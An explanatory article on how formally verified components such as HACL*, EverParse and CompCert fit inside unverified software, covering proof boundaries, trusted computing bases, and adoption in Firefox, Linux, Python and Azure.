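# Verified components inside unverified software and physical systems

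## What does it mean for one part of a system to be verified?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the program must do. The proof holds for every input that the specification covers. Testing gives weaker evidence, because a tester runs the program on only some inputs and has to infer how it behaves on the others. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, too many for any test suite to try, but a single proof can cover them all.

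CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave like the programs it receives. *QED at Large*, a survey by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), reports that Csmith, a tool that generates test programs, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers without such a proof, and none in the verified parts of CompCert.

Even CompCert had parts outside its proof. A verified component is a part of a system whose code has a checked proof, under stated assumptions. Almost all verified components run inside larger unverified systems, such as browsers, cloud networks, helicopters and trains. The verification boundary separates the code that the proof covers from everything that people trust without proof.

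A specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what is assumed about the component's inputs and its caller, and the postcondition is what must hold after the component has run. Together they form a contract, in which the postcondition is guaranteed if the precondition holds. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) gives the example of a routine in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, that transforms an array of 256 numbers. The engineers proved that if the array represents a valid polynomial, the code returns the result prescribed by the mathematical definition. They wrote that definition to follow the published standard line by line, so that reviewers could compare the two, and ran it on official test data. These checks matter because code can be proved to meet a specification that is itself wrong.

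A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. Ringer and colleagues restrict their survey to tools that produce proofs which a small checking program, the kernel, can verify. With such a tool, it does not matter who wrote the proof. At Microsoft, AI agents now write many proofs, which the kernel of the proof tool Lean accepts or rejects. Other tools require more trust. F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, passes many proof obligations to an automatic solver, which returns yes or no without a proof that a small kernel could check. *Project Everest* (Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 soundness bugs in F*, errors that could let the tool accept a false theorem, but adds that most of them need odd programs that a typical user rarely writes. Many tools also let an author deliberately leave a gap,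 called an admitted proof, which the tool accepts without checking. If the admitted step is false, any theorem that depends on it may be false too.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including compilers, proof tools, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware. These parts are called "trusted" because the guarantee depends on them, whether or not anyone has shown that they are correct.

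### Which properties the proof covers

The word "verified" has little meaning until someone names the property. Four properties are common:

- Memory safety: the program reads and writes only memory that it has allocated and not yet released.
- Functional correctness: the program's results are the ones the specification prescribes.
- Secret independence: the branches a program takes and the memory addresses it visits do not depend on secrets such as keys, so an attacker who measures them learns nothing.
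- Isolation: the system enforces a separation, so that one part cannot read or change another except through permitted channels.

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, sorts most bugs in cryptographic libraries under the first three properties. A buffer overflow breaks memory safety, a forgotten carry in long arithmetic breaks correctness, and a branch on a secret breaks secret independence. None of these properties implies another. A routine that returns zero for every input can be memory-safe but incorrect, and a decryption routine can always return the right text while its running time reveals the key.

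Proofs more often leave out availability, which is whether the service keeps running for the people who need it. A correctness proof may establish only that any answer the program returns is right, not that it returns one. Proofs also commonly leave out memory use. The source repository for CPython, the standard implementation of Python, contains code from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library. The notes beside that code list memory safety, functional correctness and secret independence as the verified properties. A program that never releases memory can still have all three, and in October 2025 the maintainers updated the same directory to fix a memory leak. The HACL* developers also did not at first fully model what happens when the computer runs out of memory. Brzuska and colleagues had to revise code and proofs to handle that case before Python could use the library.

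Timing is harder to classify because a proof may cover it at one level and miss it at another. Bhargavan notes that compilers sometimes turn source code without secret-dependent branches into machine code that has them. He adds that the developers of libcrux, a newer library, prove nothing about side channels in the compiled program. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of confidentiality. The Spectre attack later extracted secrets through small timing differences in the processor, which the proof did not consider.

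A verified component may still be unfit for its purpose if the proof leaves out a property that matters. In 2018 Google added a tool to Android for cropping images. Five years later researchers found that the cropped-out part stayed in the file, so someone who received a cropped picture of a credit card, for example, could recover what had been removed. The tool had no proof, but even a correct proof that the visible picture matched the chosen rectangle would have missed the flaw. Böhme concludes that a proof guarantees particular properties, in a particular model, under particular assumptions, and that some properties come to light only when an attacker exploits their absence. This is a reason not to treat any list of verified properties as complete. Verification still has practical value because, as Bhargavan describes, reviewers can stop looking for whole classes of bug inside the verified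 code and spend their time on the rest.

### A true theorem and an overflowing buffer

A small invented example shows how a program can fail while every proof in it stands. An engineer writes a routine that copies `len` bytes from a source to a destination buffer of 64 bytes, and proves this theorem:

> For every `len` ≤ 64, the routine writes only inside the destination buffer, and afterwards the first `len` bytes of the destination equal the first `len` bytes of the source.

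The proof tool enforces the precondition as long as the callers are verified too. If one of them tries to copy 200 bytes, the tool cannot prove that 200 ≤ 64 and rejects the code before the program runs.

The engineer now compiles the routine to C, so that an existing network server can use it. As the F* project's manual explains for its own route to C, the proofs disappear at this point and only the low-level code remains. What the server's programmers see is this declaration:

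```
void copy(uint8_t *dst, uint8_t *src, uint32_t len);
```

Suppose an unverified server uses a verified routine to copy messages into a 64-byte destination, and the routine's proof does not mention the number 64. The server receives a packet into a buffer of 1,500 bytes. The first two bytes of the packet give the length of the message, and the sender can set them to any number from 0 to 65,535. If the sender puts 200, the server passes 200 to the routine, which copies 200 bytes. The first 64 fill the destination. The other 136, which the sender also chose, overwrite whatever the program keeps next in memory, perhaps another user's data or the address of the instruction to run next.

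The theorem is still true, but it applies only when its condition holds. For this call the condition is 200 ≤ 64, which is false, so the theorem implies nothing about where the routine writes. The proof contains no mistake, and the compiler translated the routine correctly. The condition that made the routine safe existed only in the proof language, and nothing required the server's programmers to meet it.

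Real routines depend on more than one condition. The precondition of the F* project's verified memcpy example requires that both buffers are still allocated, that each has length `len`, and that they do not overlap.

The obvious repair is to restore the condition as a run-time test that returns an error if `len` is greater than 64. *Calling verified code from unverified code*, a chapter in the guide to the Rust verification tool Verus, says that functions open to unverified callers should ideally have no preconditions. In its example, a function fetches element `i` of a list. The inner version requires `i` to be smaller than the length of the list. An outer version tests this first and returns nothing if the test fails, and Verus proves that the test is sufficient. Brzuska and colleagues did the same by hand in their C libraries, moving preconditions into run-time checks to guard against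 errors in unverified client code.

Not every precondition can become a test, however. A Rust list carries its own length, but a C pointer doesn't record the size of the memory it points to or whether that memory is still allocated. The repaired routine can compare `len` with 64, but it cannot check whether the destination has 64 bytes. If a caller supplies a 32-byte buffer and asks for 50 bytes, the request passes the test and the routine writes past the end of the buffer.

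Unverified code can also do damage without making a bad call. In an ordinary C program, all the code shares one memory, so a stray write elsewhere can corrupt data the verified part relies on. *Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues, 2026) states that verified F* programs lose their formal guarantees once they are linked with unverified code, because that code may break their internal invariants by accident or under an attacker's control. An earlier paper, *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F** (2023), calls it unsound to assume that linked code behaves well. Losing the guarantee does not mean that every such program fails. Most callers of a copy routine do pass sensible lengths, but confidence that they do comes from reviewing and testing the callers, not from the proof.

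### The layers around a component

The component depends on more than its caller behaving correctly. The caller often reaches the component through glue code, which is unverified code that connects the component to its surroundings and that some engineers call a shim or a wrapper. The component also depends on the compiler, the runtime (the support code that a program needs while it runs), the operating system, the hardware, the settings that administrators choose and the people who operate the system.

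| Layer | What the guarantee takes for granted | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Every call meets the precondition | It passes 200 where the limit is 64 |
| Glue code | Data and error codes cross unchanged | It ignores an error and uses the output anyway |
| Compiler | The executable behaves like the source | It applies different rules of arithmetic |
| Runtime | Library functions behave as in the model | It has no memory left to allocate |
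| Operating system | Other programs cannot touch the component's memory | A kernel bug lets one of them in |
| Hardware | The processor matches the model of it | Its timing reveals a secret |
| Configuration | The verified code is the code that runs | An administrator switches to an unverified alternative |
| Operator | People use the system as its designers intended | Someone overrides a warning |

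A documented example for the compiler row involves KaRaMeL, which translates verified F* code to C. KaRaMeL is an unverified program, although its developers proved on paper that the core of the translation is correct. Brzuska and colleagues describe a case in which (255 + 1) / 2 gave different results in the two languages. The verified source uses 8-bit integers with a maximum of 255, so 255 + 1 wraps round to 0, and half of 0 is 0. C automatically widens small integers before it calculates, so the sum is 256 and the answer is 128. The proof therefore didn't cover the program that the machine ran. Tests exposed the mismatch, and the developers changed KaRaMeL to remove it.

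Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property. How much assurance a verified part gives a system depends on how much is lost at each of these layers. The losses differ in kind. If a caller overflows a buffer, an attacker may take over the whole program, and none of its properties can then be trusted. If a compiler introduces a branch on a secret, the code loses secret independence but still computes correct results. If an administrator turns the component off, the system loses everything the proof offered, even if there are no bugs.

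### Why engineers verify parts

A component's surroundings can undo much of what verification provides, so the natural remedy is to verify them too. Researchers have done this for small systems. The Ironclad project verified software from the kernel and drivers up to four applications. Doing the same for larger systems has mostly proved too difficult. Project Everest, which came after Ironclad, is a useful example because it was so ambitious. It began at Microsoft Research in 2016, with partners at INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University, and aimed to replace the software behind HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

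From the start, the team planned components that others could adopt one at a time, whereas users of a verified operating system would have had to replace everything they ran. The plan was still too large. According to Brzuska and colleagues, the team never took on the HTTPS protocol itself and did not finish the machine-checked proof of the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on keys. It did verify the layer that encrypts the data afterwards. Commercial users then picked the pieces they wanted. The team judged that a large monolithic system, even one built as a drop-in replacement, takes too much work to integrate and may still not do everything the old system did.

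The labor of writing proofs was part of the difficulty. Ringer and colleagues put the initial proofs for one operating-system kernel at about 20 person-years. About 13% of the roughly 35,000 lines in the original CompCert development were the compiler's working code, and the rest were specification and proof. One member of the Everest team spent more than six months on a verified library for a single common data structure, the doubly linked list. People wrote these proofs largely by hand, so the figures are a poor guide to how much work proofs take now. Andrici and colleagues used the AI model Claude to produce around 80 of the more than 900 definitions in their development, including proofs of over 200 lines that would have taken the researchers much longer to write themselves.

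Even when proofs become easier to produce, engineers still need a specification to prove the code against. Ciphers and TLS have public standards, which is a large part of why Everest's engineers chose to work on them. When they moved on to Microsoft's network virtualization software, they found little specification beyond the behaviour of the existing code. They had to read that code and test against it to work out the format of more than a hundred kinds of message, and decide whether each oddity was a mistake to correct or something other programs depended on.

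## How did verified cryptography get into browsers, operating systems and Python?

Much of the verified cryptography in everyday software comes from HACL*, a library that researchers at INRIA and Microsoft Research wrote in F*. Firefox, Python and other projects include it as C files and compile them alongside unverified C code.

Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) argued in *HACL∗* that cryptography needed proofs, citing bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Since 2016, OpenSSL had issued 11 security advisories for bugs in its core algorithms: six memory errors, three timing leaks and two mistakes in large-number arithmetic. They kept their own library small, at about 7,000 lines of C, so that they could verify all of it. They warned against mixing verified and unverified algorithms in one library, because a bug in the unverified code could overwrite memory that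 the verified code uses. Most of the programs that later adopted HACL∗ nevertheless combined it with unverified algorithms.

### From a published standard to a C file

Poly1305 is an algorithm that computes a short tag, which lets a receiver detect whether anyone has altered a message. It calculates with whole numbers modulo the prime 2^130 − 5. To add it to HACL*, an engineer first translates the standard's mathematics into a part of F* that has unlimited integers and no memory to manage. Addition takes one line:

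```
let fadd (e1:felem) (e2:felem) : felem = (e1 + e2) % prime
```

Six such lines specify all the arithmetic. People check them against the standard by eye and run them on the standard's test data, as they do with SymCrypt.

The engineer then writes a fast version in Low*, the subset of F* that can be compiled to C. Ordinary processors have no 130-bit integers, so the fast version splits each number into three pieces of 42 or 44 bits and stores each piece in a 64-bit word. It adds two numbers by adding the matching pieces, without carrying between them. The sum of two 44-bit pieces fits in 45 bits, so the carries can stay in the unused bits of each word for a while. A later step has to move them into the next piece before a word overflows. If a programmer puts that step one addition too late, the answer may be wrong only for a few rare inputs, which tests can easily miss.

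F* and its solver, Z3, check the fast version against the specification. Every memory access must be valid, and the result must match `fadd`'s. F* enforces secret independence through types. HACL* gives secret integers a type that allows addition and multiplication, but not division, comparison or use as an array index. Code that branches on a key therefore fails the check. Correct code can also fail, because the solver may need more hints.

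KaRaMeL then translates the Low* code to C, and an ordinary compiler turns the C into machine code.

| Step | What the checks establish | What users still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Specification in F* | It is well-formed and agrees with published test data | That it matches the standard |
| Fast code in Low* | Memory safety, functional correctness, secret independence | F* and Z3 |
| Translation to C | A proof on paper covers the core of the method | KaRaMeL and its hand-written support code |
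| Compilation | Nothing with GCC or Clang; correct translation with CompCert | The compiler (if not CompCert) and the processor |

Zinzindohoué and colleagues could have closed most of the gap in the last row by using CompCert, but for high-performance uses they chose GCC at a high optimization level because CompCert's output was slower. KaRaMeL's developers tried to make up for its lack of a proof by dividing it into more than 80 small passes that a person can audit and by having it recheck the program's types as it goes.

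HACL* has grown a great deal since 2017. By June 2025, according to *Project Everest*, about 245,000 lines of source yielded about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The source includes code in Vale, a language for writing verified assembly. HACL* needed under two lines of source for each line of output, far fewer than CompCert. But this comparison overstates HACL*'s advantage, because one piece of source can generate many pieces of C. For example, HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to a public key, allows 24 combinations of algorithms. The developers wrote and proved one general version, and F* generates each combination from it and rechecks the result.

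### Into Firefox

In 2017 Mozilla announced that NSS, the cryptography library in Firefox, would include HACL*'s code for Curve25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, starting with Firefox 57 that November. Mozilla believed that no other major browser had formally verified cryptographic algorithms yet. On 64-bit machines the new code carried out 19,500 of the method's basic operations per second, compared with 15,100 for the code it replaced. This is a 29% gain, although the announcement put it at almost 20%.

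*Shipping (some) HACL* (2018), by an engineer who worked on the integration, lists the conditions the code had to meet. It had to be correct, at least as fast as the old code, and written so that people could read and change it. It had to run on every platform NSS supports, or have a fallback. The two projects had to be able to exchange fixes easily, and the proof tools had to run inside NSS's test system.

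The first problem was that the C KaRaMeL originally produced was not readable enough, and its developers had to improve the translator. Even then, NSS reviewers accepted redundant conversions and needless temporary variables that they would have rejected from a human programmer. They also checked the translation, which the proof did not cover, by reading the C for errors and running the usual test data on it.

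Portability caused more work because the researchers had tried HACL* on only a few platforms, while NSS has to run on many, including some old ones. The engineers soon fixed the problems that appeared on BSD and Solaris. The hardest file to get right was a header that maps HACL*'s vector operations, which process several numbers at once, to each processor's instructions. The engineers needed several attempts to make it work on every platform. The proofs assume that each vector operation behaves as its F* specification states, so this header is part of the trusted computing base.

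Mozilla used an unusually strict test to check that its copy of the HACL* code matched the verified version. Each time a developer submitted a change to NSS, the test system ran the HACL* proofs again, generated the C and compared it with the files in NSS. The two had to match except for formatting, so the test would expose any edit made by hand. This ties the C in Firefox's source code to the proof, but it does not test whether the rest of NSS calls that C correctly.

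By the time of the 2018 account, NSS also used HACL*'s Poly1305 and the cipher ChaCha20. In June 2025, *Project Everest* reported that NSS had around 17 algorithms from HACL*, as well as an assembly version of Curve25519 from Vale. NSS by then also included post-quantum code from libcrux.

### Linux, WireGuard and the price of speed

The route into Linux began with fast code that turned out to have bugs. Programs that compute Curve25519 spend much of their time passing carries from one word to the next. Intel had added instructions that let a processor handle two chains of carries at once, and in 2017 Oliveira and colleagues used them to make the calculation much faster. Mozilla and the developers of WireGuard, a program for encrypted private networks, were interested. They became less interested when differential testing, which runs several programs on the same inputs and compares the answers,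 revealed several bugs in the code.

The Everest team built a verified version of that design. They wrote the innermost arithmetic in Vale and the layers above it in Low*. They also proved that the C and the assembly work together, including the rules for passing arguments between them. This removed a piece of glue code that other projects have to trust. The verified version was faster than any other implementation, verified or not, when the team published it. Jason Donenfeld then put it into WireGuard in the Linux kernel.

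*Project Everest* also lists mbedTLS (a TLS library for small devices), the Tezos blockchain and the ElectionGuard voting software among the users of its cryptography. It reports that much of the project's code had run in production for several years without incident. This is encouraging, but it is the developers' own assessment and predates the memory leak that Python's maintainers fixed in October 2025.

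### Python and the 64-byte block

Python adopted HACL* after a serious flaw was discovered in its SHA-3 code in 2022. SHA-3 is a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. The maintainers switched to HACL* code for SHA-224 and SHA-256 first, in February 2023, then for MD5 and SHA-1 later that month and SHA-3 in May. In April 2025 they added HACL* code for HMAC, which combines a hash function with a secret key to authenticate messages.

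In the benchmark published with the first of these changes, Python's *gh-99108* (2023), the new SHA-256 code took 3,163 nanoseconds and the old code took 5,057. SHA-256 works on 64-byte blocks, but programs supply data in pieces of any size, as it arrives from a disk or a network. The change therefore also brought in a layer that saves leftover bytes until there are enough for a block.

Suppose a program supplies 100 bytes to be hashed and then 50 more. On the first call, the HACL* code processes 64 bytes and saves the other 36 in a buffer. On the second, it uses 28 of the new bytes to fill the buffer, processes that block and saves the last 22. The code also has to handle a buffer that is exactly full or empty. A program may request the hash so far and then add more data, so the code computes that hash on a copy of its internal state.

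*Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) attributes many bugs in well-known software to interfaces of this kind, called streaming interfaces. If HACL* had offered only a verified function for whole blocks, every user would have had to write their own unverified buffering code. The developers therefore wrote one general streaming layer and proved it correct for many algorithms. The layer was hard to maintain because small changes kept breaking the solver's proofs, and the team eventually rewrote almost all of that code, spelling out the reasoning by hand.

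Even with this layer, Python needs glue code. The verified function returns an error if the total input exceeds 2^61 − 1 bytes, because SHA-256 records the length in bits as a 64-bit number, but this helps only if the caller checks for the error. The function also takes the length of each piece as a 32-bit number, which limits a piece to about 4 gigabytes. A Python object can be larger than that, so Python's own unverified code must split it first. If that code dropped the upper bits of the length, the verified function would compute a correct hash of the wrong data. Python's maintainers added a test that feeds in just over 4 gigabytes in one-megabyte pieces, which tests the running total but not the handling of one piece that exceeds the limit.

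Python's maintainers do not allow anyone to edit their copy of the HACL* files by hand. A script fetches a recorded version and makes any small adjustments, and larger changes have to go through the HACL* project. Python therefore relies on the HACL* developers to have run the proofs, whereas Mozilla's test system ran them itself. The copy is still in use, and in May 2026 the maintainers fetched a new version to repair the file that wipes memory on Cygwin, a system for running Unix software on Windows.

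### Which version runs

According to the Python 3.12 release notes, Python uses the verified HACL* versions of SHA-1, SHA-2, SHA-3 and MD5 only when OpenSSL does not provide the function. Python's HMAC code follows the same rule. On a typical installation with OpenSSL, a program that asks for SHA-256 therefore gets OpenSSL's code. BLAKE2, another hash function, is an exception because Python prefers its built-in version, which now comes from HACL*. A count of Python installations would therefore greatly overstate how often people run the verified code.

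The program must also choose code that suits the processor. Code that uses special vector or encryption instructions can be many times faster, but it crashes on a processor that lacks them. The proof of such code assumes that the instructions exist, so some part of the program has to check that the processor supports them before calling the code.

The Everest team built EverCrypt, a verified cryptographic library that examines the processor when it starts and picks the fastest suitable implementation. If the processor has Intel's instructions for AES, a standard cipher, EverCrypt uses assembly from Vale, and otherwise it uses C from HACL*. The choice cannot change the result, because the developers proved that both versions meet the same specification.

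*Project Everest* reports that by June 2025 no outside users had asked for EverCrypt's automatic selection of an implementation to suit the processor. Most already had their own detection code, which was unverified but recognized more processors, and more precisely, than EverCrypt did. Python's HMAC module, for example, contains detection code copied from another Python module. Although the team had extended verification to cover detection, it seems reasonable for these users to leave that step unverified, since an error in detection would usually cause a crash or a slow program, not a wrong hash.

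Users wanted EverCrypt to give them a uniform way to call related algorithms, so that they could switch between them by changing one line. To bring SHA-3 into Python, the developers wrote a new interface that covers all six members of the SHA-3 family. They also had to settle on a single set of error codes, because different programmers had given HACL* four different sets. A caller that tested for the wrong code could have treated a failure as a success.

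### What helped adoption

Some of the Everest team's lessons concern packaging, readability and speed more than proofs. An adopter of HACL* can copy a few files into its own source code, whereas most cryptographic libraries have to be built and distributed whole. The files are in C, which works with almost any project's existing tools. Because the C is readable, adopters could review it in the usual way and knew that they could maintain it themselves if the researchers moved on. The team also believes that many conversations about adoption would never have started if the verified code had been slower.

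Personal contact also helped. The researchers met developers at workshops, and some interned at Mozilla. The researchers also had to add features quickly enough to meet their users' deadlines. A smaller trusted computing base did not always decide whether someone adopted the code. Adopters may have chosen the code mainly for its speed, so a list of them may be a poor measure of assurance.

Around 2018 Microsoft began writing its own implementation of QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, and used Everest's TLS handshake in it. The handshake still lacked its machine-checked proof, but it already supported the new version of TLS. When Schannel, the standard TLS library in Windows, added support for that version, Microsoft switched to it.

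### Proving code already in production

Many of these difficulties arise because the verified code has to replace working code. Engineers can instead prove that the existing code is correct. Researchers had done this for individual algorithms before HACL*. Zinzindohoué and colleagues cite Appel's proof of OpenSSL's C code for SHA-256, which Behringer and colleagues extended to HMAC.

Amazon has verified parts of AWS-LC, its general-purpose cryptographic library. In *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, Boston and colleagues (2021) proved that the library's code for AES-256-GCM and SHA-384 is memory-safe and functionally correct. AES-256-GCM encrypts data and protects it against alteration, and SHA-384 is a hash function. The code mixes C and assembly for Intel-type processors. Their tool, SAW, runs the code on symbols instead of actual values and compares the resulting formulas with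 the specification. Programs that use AWS-LC benefit without having to change. But SAW has to unroll loops, so each proof covers only messages of particular lengths, and engineers have to argue separately that other lengths are safe.

Existing code is also hard to verify because it was not written with proofs in mind. The Everest team had this problem with AES-GCM, which protects over 91% of secure web traffic. Their own first assembly version was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's, so they translated OpenSSL's code into Vale and verified that. OpenSSL's code works on six blocks at once and runs the encryption 12 blocks ahead of the authentication to keep the processor busy. One researcher spent two days convinced that it was wrong in a corner case before finding and proving why it was right.

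The team later avoided some of this work by first writing a version that kept the encryption and authentication instructions apart, which took a third as many lines of proof to verify. They then used verified transformations to rearrange it into the fast version without changing its meaning. An automatic search through such rearrangements produced code up to 27% faster than OpenSSL's on some processors.

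Amazon's later work relies less on compilers. AWS-LC uses s2n-bignum, a collection of assembly routines for large-number arithmetic, for elliptic curves such as Curve25519. The s2n-bignum proofs, written in the proof assistant HOL Light, are about the machine code itself, so they don't depend on a C compiler or an assembler being correct.

Other projects verify a smaller part of an algorithm. Fiat-crypto, from MIT, generates C code for arithmetic modulo a chosen prime and a proof in the proof assistant Coq. BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Google's Chrome browser, adopted the generated code for Curve25519 and P-256, another common curve. The proof covers additions and multiplications like those in the Poly1305 example, but Google's programmers hand-wrote the code that combines them into operations on the curves.

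The boundary can also separate code verified for different properties. AWS-LC includes mlkem-native, an implementation of ML-KEM, which is a standard for agreeing on keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Its developers use CBMC to prove that the C code is free of memory errors and some related faults, and HOL Light to prove that optimized assembly routines compute the right results. The assembly therefore has a stronger guarantee than the C code that calls it.

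## What does a verified parser protect?

Unlike a hash function, a parser has to interpret its input. It works out where each field of a message begins, how long the field is and whether its value is legal. Parsers often run before any other code has checked the message, so an attacker can choose every byte the parser reads.

Parsers are easy to get wrong because one field often determines how to read the next. If a message contains its own length, the program has to calculate memory addresses from a number that a stranger supplied, and a single missing comparison can be enough to allow an attack. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Linux. In 2019 developers added a missing bounds check to the file that parses the headers of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, after that file had been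 in the kernel for at least 20 years. In *EverParse*, a talk to the internet standards body IETF, Ramananandro cites an estimate that failures of parsing and input validation cause 80% of software vulnerabilities. The estimate probably relies on a broad definition, since input validation covers much more than parsing. Ramananandro adds that a memory-safe language such as Rust helps, but that a Rust parser can still crash or misread a message.

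Parsers are also well suited to proof. The theorem about the copy routine covered only lengths up to 64, but a parser's theorem can cover every string of bytes, which leaves callers much less to get wrong. The format provides a natural specification, and programmers have long used tools that generate parsers from a description of the format. Popular ones, such as Protocol Buffers, use their own byte layout, so they can't read a format defined elsewhere, such as a TCP header.

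### From a format description to C

*EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2019) presents a framework that generates verified parsers, originally for TLS messages inside verified F* programs. Swamy and colleagues later adapted it for ordinary C programs. The programmer describes a format in 3D, a language that looks like C's type declarations, and the tool produces C code that checks messages against the description.

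Suppose a file server accepts two kinds of message. The first byte gives the type, which is 1 for text to display and 2 for a request to delete a file. The second byte gives the length of the payload. Text can be up to 64 bytes long, and a deletion request carries a 4-byte file number. In 3D this becomes:

```
typedef struct _Message {
  UINT8 Type   { Type == 1 || Type == 2 };
  UINT8 Length { Length <= 64 && (Type == 1 || Length == 4) };
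  UINT8 Payload[:byte-size Length];
} Message;
```

The braces hold conditions, which can refer to earlier fields. EverParse translates the description into F* and checks that its arithmetic is safe. For example, it rejects a condition that subtracts one field from another unless an earlier test rules out a negative result.

The F* library contains a general validator that can check a message against any 3D description, and its developers proved it correct once for all descriptions. It would be slow to run directly, because it would have to interpret the description again for each message. EverParse therefore fills in one particular description and simplifies the program until only the checks for that format remain. KaRaMeL translates the result to C:

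```
BOOLEAN CheckMessage(uint8_t *base, uint32_t len);
```

The proof shows that this function is memory-safe, that its arithmetic never overflows, and that it returns true exactly when a well-formed message starts at `base`. It has to accept every valid message as well as reject malformed ones, because a parser that rejected valid messages would cut off honest users. As with HACL*, users still have to trust F*, Z3 and KaRaMeL. They also have to trust the program that translates 3D's notation into F*.

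### Which messages pass

The table shows what `CheckMessage` does with several inputs, written as hexadecimal bytes.

| Bytes received | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `01 02 48 69` | Accepted | The text "Hi" |
| `01` | Rejected | No length byte |
| `03 00` | Rejected | No such type |
| `01 C8` and 200 more bytes | Rejected | 200 is over the limit of 64 |
| `01 28 48 69` | Rejected | Length is 40, but only 2 bytes follow |
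| `02 02 07 00` | Rejected | A file number needs 4 bytes |
| `02 04 07 00 00 00` | Accepted | A request to delete file 7 |

The verified parser rejects the message with a stated length of 40, which a careless handwritten parser might accept, displaying 38 bytes of whatever came next in memory.

The parser accepts the deletion request even if file 7 belongs to someone else. Checking the bytes alone could not prevent this, because the same six bytes are harmless when the file's owner sends them. The code that handles the request after parsing has to check who sent it, and the proof does not cover that code.

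The caller can also make mistakes. The proof assumes that `base` points to at least `len` bytes. Suppose the server receives four bytes into a buffer of 1,500 and passes 1,500 as `len`. The assumption holds because the buffer is that big. But the function now accepts the message with a length of 40, and the server treats leftovers from an earlier packet as part of the text. A caller that ignores the function's result gets no protection.

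### Bytes that change during the check

An attacker can sometimes alter a message while the parser is reading it. Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, has this problem because a virtual machine, called the guest, can share memory with the host computer to avoid copying every packet.

Suppose the host reads the length byte of a deletion request from shared memory, finds the permitted value of 4, and then reads the byte again when it copies the payload. If the guest changes the byte to 200 between the two reads, the host copies 200 bytes into space meant for 4. Each line of the host's code may look correct, and a test would expose the error only if the byte changed between the reads.

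EverParse validators never read the same byte twice, so the guest cannot change a byte between two reads. In EverParse's F* model, reading a byte uses up the permission to read it, so F* rejects any validator that reads a byte again. The guest can still change bytes during the single pass, and the host may then see a mixture of old and new ones. But the guest could have sent that mixture in the first place, and the validator checks the bytes it reads.

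The danger would return if later code read the shared memory again. The engineers therefore used 3D's actions, small pieces of code that run as soon as the validator has checked a field. These actions copy the field into memory that the guest cannot reach, and the rest of the host's code uses the copy. F* proves that actions are memory-safe and change only the memory they are supposed to. It does not prove that they store the right values, so an action that copied the wrong field would still pass verification.

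### Network messages in Azure

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can run virtual machines for different customers on one physical computer. The Virtual Switch component passes network messages between these machines and the network card. It runs in the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploited a parsing bug there might take over the whole computer. In some configurations, virtual machines also treat the host as untrusted, so both sides have to check what they receive.

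*Project Everest* reports that, since 2021, EverParse code has checked the encapsulation headers of every network message entering or leaving Azure's virtual network. These headers wrap the customer's data as it crosses that network.

Swamy and colleagues described nearly 100 kinds of message in four protocols for this component, using 5,026 lines of 3D. EverParse generated 22,393 lines of C and 1,057 lines of header files from these descriptions in 82 seconds on a laptop. The programmers therefore have less than a quarter as much text to review and maintain, in a notation without pointer arithmetic. The Windows build system reruns the generator when someone changes a description, and by June 2025 nobody had patched the generated C by hand.

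The product team would accept at most 2% more processor cycles per byte. The new parsers met this limit. In some configurations they were slightly faster than the old code, because a parser that never rereads the input can avoid some defensive copying. Microsoft did not publish the detailed measurements, so outsiders cannot check them.

A separate security team reviewed the parsers and attacked them with fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of random or altered inputs. They found no bugs in the parsing code. But the parsers rejected nearly everything that several of the fuzzers produced, so those fuzzers no longer tested the code behind the parsers. The parsers were shielding that code from malformed messages, but attackers could still send it well-formed ones. The engineers therefore began using the 3D descriptions to help fuzzers produce valid messages. Swamy and colleagues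 state that verified parsing gives no formal assurance about Virtual Switch as a whole.

### Two encodings of one value

Some programs also need a format to be non-malleable, meaning that each value has only one valid encoding. CBOR, a compact binary format similar to the text format JSON, does not have this property in general. For example, it can encode the number 10 as the single byte `0A` or as the two bytes `18 0A`.

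Suppose a server stores a hash of each request it has carried out so that it can refuse repeats. An attacker copies a request and replaces `0A` with `18 0A`, a longer encoding of the same number. The hash is different, so the server carries out the request again. A parser can read both encodings correctly and still permit this attack. Programs that sign messages or compare their hashes therefore often use deterministic CBOR, a stricter version that requires the shortest form of each number and a fixed order for the entries of a table.

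*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that deterministic CBOR is non-malleable. It also introduced PulseParse, a successor to EverParse that can generate C or Rust. PulseParse better supports writing messages as well as reading them, and it can handle nested formats, which 3D could not.

A parser usually calls itself for each nested item and uses more memory at each level, so an attacker can exhaust the memory with a deeply nested message. PulseParse checks CBOR with a counter instead. The counter starts at 1, for the one item expected. For each item, the validator subtracts 1 and adds the number of items inside it. For example, the bytes `82 01 02` encode a list of two numbers. The list changes the counter from 1 to 2, and the two numbers bring it down to 0, which ends the check. F* proves that this loop accepts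 the right messages. The proof does not cover the claim about memory, because the logic cannot express stack use, but the developers support that claim by pointing out that the code has no recursive functions.

The generated code was faster than two unverified libraries, QCBOR and TinyCBOR, at some tasks and slower at others. Looking up an entry in a large table took 138 microseconds, compared with 282 for QCBOR and 306 for TinyCBOR. Writing a very large nested list took 2.06 seconds, compared with 0.75 for QCBOR and 1.23 for TinyCBOR. The developers had not yet optimized their code.

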